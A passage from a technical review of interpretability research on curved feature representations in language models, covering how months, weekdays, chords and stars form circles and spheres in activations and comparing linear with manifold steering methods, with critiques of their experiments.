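where K depends only on the interval between the two favourite times. The table for all seasonal words is then circulant, and the months are just twelve of its rows.

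The leading eigenvalues of this larger table, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the blanked block always has 144 entries. So with enough seasonal words, blanking the block hardly changes the leading eigenvectors, and the months keep their positions through their links to words like "ski" and "beach".

Karkada and colleagues tested this with much smaller tables. A table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, even with the entries for pairs of months blanked. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover the order. This is fairly strong evidence for the hidden variable, at least in word embeddings. Filtering a few telling sentences out of the training text would therefore probably not remove this kind of curve.

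### Chords and stars

Shifting every month forward by one is a symmetry, because it leaves the table of co-occurrences almost unchanged. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the argument to other symmetries. They proved that whenever a group of rearrangements leaves the table unchanged, the coordinates of the embeddings come from a standard set of functions for that group. For shifts around a circle, these functions are the sines and cosines above.

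The second example is the 24 major and minor chords. Music theorists have long known that transposition (moving every chord up by the same interval) and inversion (which exchanges major and minor) form a group. Across 371 Bach chorales, this symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in how often chords appear near each other, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor. In the leading plane of the embeddings, these follow the circle of fifths, in which each chord is a fifth above the last. The match with the predicted positions was 0.98 for Bach and 0.91 for ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

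The third example comes from a much larger model. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found earlier in 2026 that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of waves on a circle. The slowest harmonics give the sphere itself, and faster ones should follow. Storan and colleagues found them in this order in five of seven models. In the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, the slowest harmonics matched with a cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects, and the next set matched with a cosine of 0.73, compared with 0.17.

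Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in text. In four old stargazing guides, totalling 131,000 words or symbols, the match between co-occurrence and position in the sky was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia, the two were unrelated, mostly because the names have other meanings there. So the curve depends on the kind of text. They add that many families of words will have no such symmetry, and the theory makes no prediction for them.

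### What later layers can read from a curve

Modell and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on usefulness. Suppose a model stores a quantity z, between 0 and 1, on a straight line, so that the activation is a + z·b for two fixed vectors a and b. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of this activation, with weights w:

w·(a + z·b) = w·a + z·(w·b)

The result is a straight-line function of z whatever the weights are, so it can't peak in the middle.

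If the activation is instead (z, z²), the points lie on a parabola. The weights (0, 1) then give z², and the weights (1, −1) give z − z², which peaks at z = ½. Adding coordinates for z³ and higher powers lets a weighted sum compute more functions. For months on a circle, a weighted sum can peak once a year, in any month, depending on the weights. With the saddle's extra coordinates, it can also peak twice a year, or more sharply in one season. A reward head also computes a single weighted sum, so it has the same limits.

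Modell and colleagues call this a working hypothesis, and it can't fully explain the curves. Word embeddings form the circle even though they have no later layers to use it. GPT-2 also has the circles, but when Engels and colleagues tested it on adding days to a weekday and months to a month, it got only 8 of 49 and 10 of 144 questions right. The statistics of text are therefore enough to produce a curve. Usefulness could still explain why a model keeps or reshapes one, and editing the weekday circle in larger models does change their answers.

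### Distance along the curve

A curve could put values in the right order without its distances meaning anything, and Modell and colleagues treat order and distance as separate claims. They describe a feature as a set of values z with a distance d(z, z′) between each pair, such as the number of years between two dates, and write φ(z) for the unit vector that represents z.

Their Hypothesis 1 is that φ is continuous and gives each value its own vector. The representation then has the same connections as the feature itself, so an interval becomes a curve with two ends and a cycle becomes a closed loop. Hypothesis 2 adds that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the distance between the values and falls as it grows:

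cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²), where the slope g′(0) is negative

Theorem 1 says that if both hold, the length of any path along the curve is a fixed multiple of the length of the corresponding path through the feature's values:

length on the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the feature

The proof starts from the fact that the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For values a small distance d apart, the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)·d², so the vectors are about √(−2g′(0))·d apart. Adding up many of these small steps gives the theorem. The straight-line distance between far-apart points isn't guaranteed to be proportional to the difference in their values.

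The evidence on years favours Hypothesis 1. Modell and colleagues took GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours, and ranked the points by their distance from 1900 along these links. The ranking matched calendar order almost perfectly (Kendall correlation 0.97, Spearman over 0.99).

However, recent years lay further apart along the curve than early ones. Lengths along the curve fitted much better (a correlation of 0.99) when the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years from it to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after an even one had failed, so the fit is more a good description of one model than a confirmed prediction. The uneven spacing also departs from Karkada and colleagues' assumption that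 only the gap between two years matters.

### Whether the plots create the curves

PCA can't create the bend in these pictures, even though it reduces thousands of dimensions to two or three. It is a linear projection, and a linear projection P maps the line a + t·b to P·a + t·(P·b), which is another straight line or a single point. So if the projected points lie on a curve, the originals do too. But a projection can flatten a curve, as the early two-dimensional pictures of the months did.

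One better reason for caution is that the waves in a PCA plot may reflect only smooth data, as with the line-breaking helix. Another is that a circle is weak evidence if the researcher used the labels to choose the projection, because twelve points in thousands of dimensions can almost always be projected exactly onto a circle, in any order. PCA doesn't use the labels, so calendar order in a PCA plot is real evidence, but a projection fitted to the labels needs to be tested on new examples.

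Distance-based methods can also mislead. The rank correlations rely on nearest-neighbour links, which can join points that are far apart along a curve but close together in space. Modell and colleagues warn that these short-circuits cause enormous errors in the measured distances, and that researchers often have to remove the bad links by hand.

### Features that form lines and clusters

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared several shapes for the same feature. For each shape, they calculated the distances it implies between the labelled values, then fitted a linear projection into three dimensions that reproduced those distances as closely as possible. They scored the fit on held-out examples. The prompts described three people and asked which of them met some condition. The table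 gives the best-scoring shape in five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

| Quantity in the prompt | What the model had to find | Best-fitting shape |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Who was first | Circle in all five |
| Date | Who was born in a given season | Clusters in all five |
| Date | Who was born in a cold or warm month | Clusters in three, logarithmic semicircle in two |
| Time of day | Who acted last | Circle in four, semicircle in one |
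| Time of day | Who acted in a given part of the day | Clusters in all five |
| Historical event, 1900–2000 | Who is oldest | Semicircle in all five |
| Duration | Whose event ends first | Logarithmic line in all five |
| How often something recurs | Who does it most often | Logarithmic line in all five |

So curvature is not universal. Durations and frequencies appeared as lines on which days, weeks, months and years are about equally spaced, though Tiblias and colleagues warn that they spaced the values in their prompts the same way. The lines, unlike the circles, could also result from projection, which can flatten a curve, so a good fit to a line doesn't rule out bending in the dimensions left out.

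Dates formed a circle or a set of clusters depending on the question. Co-occurrence in the training text can't explain that by itself, because the dates were the same each time. This is some of the best support for the argument from usefulness. None of these experiments measured reward models, but if a different question can turn a circle into clusters, training on preferences might reshape a feature too.

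Different shapes often had similar errors. For cities in Llama-3.2-3B, a sphere fitted best, with an error of about 0.10, compared with 0.12 for distances along the globe's surface and 0.145 for a flat map. Random labels did far worse (0.63 against 0.11 in one task), so the method separates structure from noise better than it separates one shape from another. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a feature with several shapes at once.

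Nobody knows how common curved features are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2. On their main measure of whether a group is truly multidimensional, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers could interpret few of the other groups, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method was missing them.

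## Weekdays: steering in a straight line and steering along the curve

A researcher who wants to change a curved feature can move the activation in a straight line or along the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Its main example is a set of 49 questions, one for each pairing of a day with a number from one to seven, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The paper also uses 84 similar questions about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages.

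### One curve for the activations and one for the answers

They recorded Llama's activation at layer 28, at the last token before the answer, and averaged it over all questions with the same answer. The average for Wednesday, for example, includes "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". They kept the top 64 principal components and, in that space, fitted a spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, that passes exactly through every average. The splines for days and months close into loops, while those for letters and ages have two ends. The days fall in calendar order, as we would expect from the statistics of text. We write s(u) for the activation at position u along the curve.

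The second curve describes the model's answers. Llama gives a probability to every possible next token. Wurgaft and colleagues added up the probabilities for the different spellings of each day and put everything else in an "other" category, so each answer became a list of eight numbers. They averaged these lists for each correct answer and fitted another spline through the averages. To measure how far apart two lists p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance:

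d(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

This is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that have nothing in common. The answers form a loop too, because when Llama puts most of the probability on Wednesday, it puts much of the rest on Tuesday and Thursday.

Distances along the two curves match closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations match the answers less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

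Part of the agreement between the curves is inevitable, because both pass through the same values in the same order, so the distance along either one has to grow with the number of steps between two values. The figures of 0.999 therefore show little more than that neither curve has wildly uneven steps. The low straight-line figures are more informative, because they show that for ages, the straight-line distance between two activations is a poor predictor of how different the answers will be.

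### Why a straight path leaves the curve

Both kinds of steering start at one average, h₀, and end at another, h₁, as t goes from 0 to 1:

linear steering: h(t) = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

manifold steering: h(t) = s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two averages on the curve. Linear steering blends the two activations, while manifold steering blends their positions and then looks up the activation at the resulting point on the curve. Both methods give the same activations at the ends and differ only in between.

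Suppose that the curve is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, so that every real activation is exactly 1 from the centre. If the two endpoints are an angle θ apart, the straight path's squared distance from the centre is

(1 − t)² + t² + 2t(1 − t)·cos θ = 1 − 2t(1 − t)(1 − cos θ)

This distance is below 1 everywhere between the endpoints and smallest halfway, where it is cos(θ/2). Seven evenly spaced days are about 51.4 degrees apart, so the midpoint is 0.90 from the centre for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the activation has lost more than three-quarters of the length that distinguishes one day from another.

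A flat circle doesn't fully explain what happens to the answers, though. If later layers score each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's vector, then halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.20, and Monday and Thursday each score 0.05. The days in between would still score highest, though only by a small margin.

The result changes if the circle bends out of its plane, as the calendar saddle does. Suppose each day has two more coordinates that go round twice as fast on a circle two-thirds the size, roughly the proportion that Storan and colleagues found for months in Wikipedia. At the midpoint, Monday and Thursday now score 0.41 each, while Tuesday and Wednesday score −0.05. Monday has the highest score before the midpoint and Thursday has it afterwards, so Tuesday and Wednesday never score highest.

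### The answers along each path

Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each path, inserted each one at layer 28 of Llama in 16 different questions, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle the "other" category sometimes had more probability than any single day. Goodfire's account of its own work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes a straight path on which the predicted tokens weren't even days of the week.

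The researchers measured how far each answer p was from the nearest point q on the curve of natural answers, using −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if p and q are identical. They then added up these distances over the 50 points.

| Task | Departure along the curve | Departure in a straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
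| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

Manifold steering is about 2.8 times better on average. The absolute size of the departure varies much more between tasks. Dividing by 50 gives an average of 0.019 per point for straight-line steering on weekdays, so the overlap with a natural answer, Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), is typically about 98%. For ages, the overlap is about 76% in a straight line and 90% along the curve. A sudden jump from Monday to Thursday adds little to this measure, because the answers on either side of the jump are both natural. The weekday figures therefore understate the difference between the two paths for someone who wants to stop at Tuesday.

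The contrast also appears when the order of the values can't have come from the training text. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned 25 arbitrary words to the cells of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word walk between neighbouring cells. From this alone, the model learned to predict neighbouring words, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed the row or the column and left the other nearly fixed, while straight paths again produced jumps. In a small video model that predicts the motion of a car in a valley, straight paths produced a blurred or uncertain car, while paths along the curve moved it smoothly uphill.

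### Starting from the answers

The experiment also works in reverse. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the curve of natural answers, divided it into 20 steps, and searched for activations that would make Llama give those answers. The search began from a straight line and didn't use the fitted activation curve, so its starting point didn't bias it toward a bend.

The optimised paths bent towards the curve. An R² of 1 would mean that a path lay exactly on the curve. The optimised paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, whereas straight lines scored 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23. For ages, the optimised paths scored only 0.47, against 0.24 for straight lines. This lower score may be partly because the spline for ages was forced exactly through 91 averages, so it probably follows their noise as well as their trend.

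This is better evidence than the correlations, since the path could have gone elsewhere. But R² only measures fit in the directions the curve spans, so drift at right angles to them doesn't lower it. For every task except weekdays, the researchers also added a small penalty to keep the search from drifting towards activations with unusually large norms. The need for this penalty suggests that unnatural activations can also produce natural answers.

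### How much of the gain comes from the curve

The two methods in the main comparison differed both in the path they followed and in how much of the activation they replaced. Manifold steering replaced only the part of each question's activation in the 64 PCA directions. Linear steering replaced the whole activation with a blend of two averages, which removed everything specific to the question. Some of the unnatural answers may come from that loss rather than from the straight path.

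In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) confined straight-line and spline steering to the same 64 dimensions in the instruction-tuned version of the model, and the spline's advantage almost vanished. For weekdays, the departure from natural answers on their scale was 0.1014 with the straight line and 0.1011 with the spline. The straight line did slightly better for months and ages, and the spline did slightly better for letters.

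However, neither method steered well in this set-up. At the end of a weekday path, the target day had only about 5% of the probability, and it was the most likely token for 29% of pairs. We can't learn much about which path is more natural if neither reaches the target. We still don't know how much of the original factor of 2.8 is due to the curve. In a fair test, both methods would replace the same part of the activation and reach the target.

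The linear baseline also differs from most steering in practice because it moves between two known averages, with new endpoints for every pair of days, whereas researchers usually add the same vector whatever the prompt. On a circle, a fixed vector can move some days in the wrong direction. With Monday at 0 degrees on a unit circle, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is 1.32 from the centre. The nearest day to this point is Thursday, so the vector that moves Monday one day later moves Friday roughly one day earlier.

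Interpolating between averages rules out that mistake, which makes straight-line steering look better than it would with an ordinary steering vector, but it also fails to preserve the rest of the prompt's activation, as adding a vector would have done. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a feature's curvature reduces the effectiveness of an ordinary steering vector. And if the aim is only to turn Monday into Thursday, adding the difference between their averages leads to the same endpoint as following the curve.

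### Whether anything lies between the days

A spline supplies an activation for every position between Monday and Tuesday, whether or not the model produces one there. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that Llama's weekday circle is better described as seven separate states arranged in a ring.

They took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the activation for the day's name along the curve at a steady speed. At layer 2, this changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. Moving along the curve affected Llama's later activations 3.7 times as strongly between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The output changed smoothly only when they steered at layer 28, close to the output. They found the same contrast between early and late layers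 with Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions, so the smooth transitions depend partly on the choice of layer.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between days on the weekday circle represent the time of day. They reproduced the shift towards the next day that Engels and colleagues had found for phrases such as "very late on Monday". For clock times, however, the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the time that Llama predicted for a train by about a minute. Moving it equally far off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Positions between days therefore probably don't represent the time of day.

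Uncertainty moves activations towards the centre. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed in line with one of the two days but were 21–27% closer to the centre when the wording favoured neither. Activations inside the circle are therefore not entirely unnatural, and steering in a straight line through it may partly act like a loss of confidence.

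In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were so widely scattered that the ring could look filled in. Gupta and colleagues swapped all seven days into each of 32,799 excerpts and found that the preceding words mostly shift the ring as a whole. After they subtracted that shift, the typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, and the activations formed seven clusters.

Despite these results, the circle still gives the days in the right order, and a path along it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, which a straight path misses. But we need separate evidence before treating a position between two averages as a value of the feature. Weekdays may also be a hard case for continuity because there are only seven.

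### Shifting an average without changing the spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* studies a quantity with many intermediate values. In its experiments, Llama-3.2-1B receives a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely match the distribution that produced the list. When the researchers varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700 and kept its standard deviation (its spread) at 100, the average activations traced a curve.

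To move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500, linear steering adds half of a difference-of-means vector:

h + ½(average for a mean of 700 − average for a mean of 300)

*The Shape of Beliefs* reports that this raised the mean of the output but also made the spread much larger, though the steering was meant to leave the spread unchanged. The spread stayed much closer to 100 when the steering followed a spline through the averages for intermediate means.

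Linear steering doesn't have to widen the distribution. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a number x under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is −(x − μ)²/2σ². Averaging this for means of 300 and 700 gives −(x − 500)²/2σ² plus another constant, which is a distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. A model whose activations stored these log-probabilities exactly would respond perfectly to linear steering. The widening comes from how Llama represents distributions, so we can only find it by experiment.

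Llama also produces a wide spread without steering. When the mean of the numbers in the list switched from 300 to 700, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. As with weekdays, steering in a straight line may therefore produce something like the model's ordinary uncertainty. That would make the result less unusual than "off-manifold" suggests, though still not the intended effect.

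The researchers also fitted a curve for changes in spread at a fixed mean, but adding the two curves didn't reproduce the activations when both the mean and the spread changed. A curve measured at one spread may therefore be wrong at another.

### Changing the year of a song

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, steered facts that Llama 2 7B had learned in training. The data were 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Instead of predicting the release year itself, the manifold probe searches for smooth functions of the year that a weighted sum of the activation can predict well, and then finds the direction that encodes each one. For a year z, this gives

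φ(z) = f₁(z)·u₁ + f₂(z)·u₂ + f₃(z)·u₃

where the f's are the functions and the u's are the directions. As z changes, φ(z) traces a curve. Unlike a spline through averages, it draws on all the years at once, so it doesn't need a reliable average for each.

To steer Llama 2 towards a year, Modell added 100·φ(z) to the activation at the last token of a work's title and then asked for its release date. The test covered 1,400 works held out from the probe's training, with 70 target years at every layer. This shifted the model's answers towards the target year with some success. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. The model still answered with a year about as often as without steering, except when the target was in the 1950s.

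This is good evidence that the directions in the curve affect the model's answers, and it uses real prompts with a vector added to them. It is weaker evidence that staying on the curve helps. The probe estimates that the year contributes φ(z) to the activation, so adding a hundred times that amount lands far off the curve. In effect, each target year gets its own steering vector. The experiment also didn't test a single fixed vector for "later", which might have done nearly as well.

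### What the method requires

To fit a spline, researchers need labelled examples to average for each value, and they need to know whether the values form a line or a loop. Days, months and ages meet both conditions. For a trait such as power-seeking, researchers don't start with an agreed list of values or an agreed order for them.

Oozeer and colleagues tried to avoid the labels by training a small network on how much the model's output probabilities differ from one prompt to another. Their method needs a list of the possible answers, but not their order or a label for each prompt. For weekdays, it reached the target more reliably than either baseline and departed from natural answers by 0.0085, about a twelfth as much as the baselines did. It also took the most natural path for months, but it did worse than both baselines for letters and ages (0.53 for ages, against 0.19 for the straight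 line). The comparison was again uneven, because the new method replaced the whole activation and the baselines changed only 64 dimensions of it.

In the language-model tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues used, the feature and the output are almost the same. The activation represents Wednesday, the next token is "Wednesday", and only a few layers separate the two. The match between the curves is therefore less surprising than it would be for a quantity in the middle of a longer computation. The researchers list studying such quantities as future work.

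None of these experiments tested a reward model. A reward model outputs a single score, so it has no direct equivalent of the curve of natural answers. Researchers could still fit a curve to its activations. Response length would be an easy feature to start with, because it has a known order and can be labeled by counting words.

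## Personality and safety traits: testing whether abstract concepts are curved

People who supply preferences for reward models judge qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Unlike the weekdays that Wurgaft and colleagues studied, these qualities have no agreed order. Researchers usually have only two groups of examples, such as power-seeking answers and modest ones. Averaging each group gives only two points, which always lie on a straight line, so this method can't reveal a curve.

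Most of the evidence for curvature comes from concepts with an order or a scale, such as the colours and temperatures in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). *The Shape of Beliefs* lists the extension from numbers to ordinary language as an open problem. For abstract traits, researchers have to look for curvature indirectly, for example by checking whether curved steering works better than straight steering.

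### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, developed a curved form of steering that needs only two groups of examples. It uses a polynomial kernel,

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p

where x and y are activations, γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. This equals the dot product of two much longer vectors, which contain products of the original coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. A straight line in the longer space usually corresponds to a curve in activation space.

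For example, suppose activations lie on the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and we square each one's coordinates. The squares always add up to 1, so the squared points lie on a straight line. The midpoint of that line is (½, ½), which corresponds to the activation (0.71, 0.71), still at distance 1 from the centre. Averaging the original endpoints instead gives (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre.

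The method has four steps:

1. Run PCA on the activations of both groups in the kernel's space and keep the leading components. This gives a map φ from activations to a short list of coordinates.
2. Average φ(h) over each group, and scale the difference between the two averages to length 1. Call the result d.
3. For each new token, compute φ(h) and map it straight back to an activation h′. Keep the remainder, r = h − h′.
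4. Add α·d to φ(h), where α is the steering strength, map the result back, and add r.

Mapping back is only approximate, because most points in the kernel's space don't correspond to any activation. Adding r back preserves what the leading components can't represent, which may include much of what is specific to the prompt. With p = 1, the method reduces to ordinary straight steering.

Raval and colleagues first compared curved steering (Curveball) with straight steering on artificial data. They placed two groups of points on separate patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions, and varied κ from 0.1 to 20. A larger κ makes the sphere more sharply curved. Below κ = 2, the two methods performed about equally well. Above about 8, straight steering pushed points far from the data, and above 10, Curveball kept them about three times closer to the data than straight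 steering did.

But as κ rises, the sphere's radius shrinks by a factor of 200 while the range of steering strengths stays the same, so the same straight push becomes 200 times larger relative to the sphere. Some of the failure is therefore overshooting, which a user could avoid by choosing a smaller strength.

They then steered two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviours, the models chose between two answers, and the table shows the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer matching the behaviour. For four tones, a language model scored open-ended responses from 0 to 100, and the table shows the rise in that score.

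| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, straight | Phi, Curveball | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness (as an AI) | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
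| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight open-ended ones, with one tie. So the claim that it consistently outperforms straight steering holds only for multiple-choice answers. Even there, the Phi results are odd, because straight steering hardly changed Phi's choices but raised its scores for tone by 61 to 90 points. The steering strengths tried on the multiple-choice questions may have been too small.

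### A ratio that a flat space can also produce

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly. They trained several variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress each activation into a short code z and reconstruct it with a decoder f(z). For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they computed

R = (length of the shortest path from z₁ to z₂) / |z₁ − z₂|

They found many values well above 1, and different distributions for different concepts, and concluded that the activations don't form a flat space.

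However, the numerator and denominator of this ratio have different units. Raval and colleagues measure each step along the path by how far the decoder's output moves, so the numerator is in units of activations, while the denominator is in units of the code. Suppose the decoder is f(z) = 3z. The activations then lie in a flat space, but R is 3 for every pair of points. If the decoder instead maps the code (a, b) to (3a, b), R varies from 1 to 3 depending on the direction from one point to the other. A flat but rescaled space can therefore produce both a high ratio and a spread of ratios.

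Rescaling is also likely in practice. Training pushes the codes towards a bell curve with a spread of about 1, however widely the activations are scattered. The decoder then has to stretch the codes to match the activations, so a concept with more scattered activations could have a higher ratio without being more curved. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the decoders disagree. The ratio therefore only proves that distances between codes don't equal distances between activations, which we would expect with or without curvature.

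A better test would divide the path length, without the allowance for disagreement, by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations, |f(z₁) − f(z₂)|. This ratio is 1 for any linear decoder, however much it stretches the codes, and π/2 (about 1.57) for opposite points on a circle.

### Distances between personas

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) compared curvature with rescaling in *PersonaManifold*. They gave three open models about 2,000 descriptions of characters, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and averaged the activations for each character over 40 questions. They also recorded how the models behaved in each role and built 10,000 triplets, each with one character, a second who behaves similarly and a third who behaves differently. A good measure of distance between activations should place the second character closer to the first than the third.

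| Distance | Rescales directions | Follows the data | Correct triplets (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | No | No | 62.1% |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | No | 64.3% |
| Isomap | No | Yes | 65.8% |
| Xu and colleagues' own | Yes, locally | Yes | 68.2% |

Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by how much the characters vary along it, but keeps the space flat. Isomap follows the data by adding up short steps between neighbouring characters. Mahalanobis distance gained 2.2 points and Isomap gained 3.7, and the order was the same in the other two models.

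This is better evidence of curvature than the autoencoder ratio, but the effect is small. Guessing would score 50%. The triplets are also easy, because the similar character comes from the nearest 5% in behaviour and the different one from the farthest 20%. Measuring distance in short steps between neighbours can also improve the score when the data form separate clusters, and Xu and colleagues found dense clusters of similar professions. They estimate that the characters occupy a surface of 15 to 23 dimensions, so even if that surface is curved, it doesn't provide a curve from less honest to more honest.

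Straight directions also capture much of personality. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares a model's directions for different traits with people's impressions of characters. The relations between traits were strongly aligned in the model and in people's impressions, and the model's two main axes matched warmth and competence.

### Correct and incorrect answers

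*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the correctness of answers, a property close to honesty. It tested 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, on questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe reached an AUC between 0.80 and 0.97, depending on the model.

If the boundary between correct and incorrect answers were strongly curved, a nonlinear classifier should do better than a linear probe. But in the 2 to 8 dimensions that separated the answers best, every alternative tested, including a kernel method and nearest neighbours, came within 0.02 of the linear probe. So did assigning each answer to the group with the closer average. Splitting each group into two or three clusters made the results slightly worse.

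So a curved boundary seems unlikely, at least for detecting misconceptions. The representation itself could still be curved, since a linear probe can read a quarter circle perfectly. The experiment also used only two labels, so it had no intermediate values that could reveal a bend.

### How often steering backfires

A fixed steering vector can be unreliable. Braun tested 36 datasets covering behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, adding a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors worked on average, but they made the model less likely to choose the intended answer on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

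Besides low agreement between the examples (measured by the cosine similarity of each pair's difference with the steering vector), overlap between the two groups along the steering direction also predicted which behaviours would steer badly. Braun measured the groups' separation as

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the groups' average positions along that direction and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. When d′ was low, steering had less effect and backfired more often.

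Braun attributes low agreement to nonlinear representations, but it can have other causes. The examples differ in their final answer, which in many datasets is "A" or "B". If the intended answer is "A" for some questions and "B" for others, each difference also contains the difference between the letters. Suppose the behaviour contributes (1, 0) to every difference and the letter contributes (0, 2) or (0, −2) equally often. The average is (1, 0), the correct direction, but its cosine similarity with each difference is only 1/√5, or about 0.45, even though the representation in this example has no curvature.

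Braun also found that a logistic regression probe separated the two groups with little overlap, even for behaviours that steered badly. This is weak evidence that the information is linearly readable, because Braun tested the probe on the same 1,000 activations used to fit it. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

In an earlier paper from the same project, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about the cause. They conclude only that steering is unreliable when the behaviour has no coherent direction.

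### Predicting where steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens to test whether a model's output layer can decode a concept. The logit lens applies the final output layer to an activation from an earlier layer, and the test checks whether the top token is the right answer. Across 24 binary concepts, the correlation between accuracy at the best layer and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation is a floor effect, because steering also fails for concepts the lens can't decode at all. Among the decodable concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

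Billa then trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the activation before it reaches the output layer. On geography questions in Gemma 2 2B, this raised the best accuracy from 28% to 100%. Billa interprets such gaps as evidence of nonlinear encoding, which a difference-of-means vector can't exploit.

But the logit lens reads only the fixed directions that the output layer uses, while a linear probe learns its direction from data. Billa fitted a logistic regression probe that scored above 93% at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. The probe's task was easier than picking one token out of about 256,000, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result suggests that much of the information the logit lens misses is linearly readable along other directions.

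The choice of layer can therefore matter more than the shape of the feature. Researchers typically steer at a middle layer, but steering Gemma from London towards Paris worked at layer 22 and did nothing at layer 13. Billa didn't test reward models, but one could easily run a similar check on them by applying the reward head to activations from earlier layers.

### Why adding a probe can be wrong

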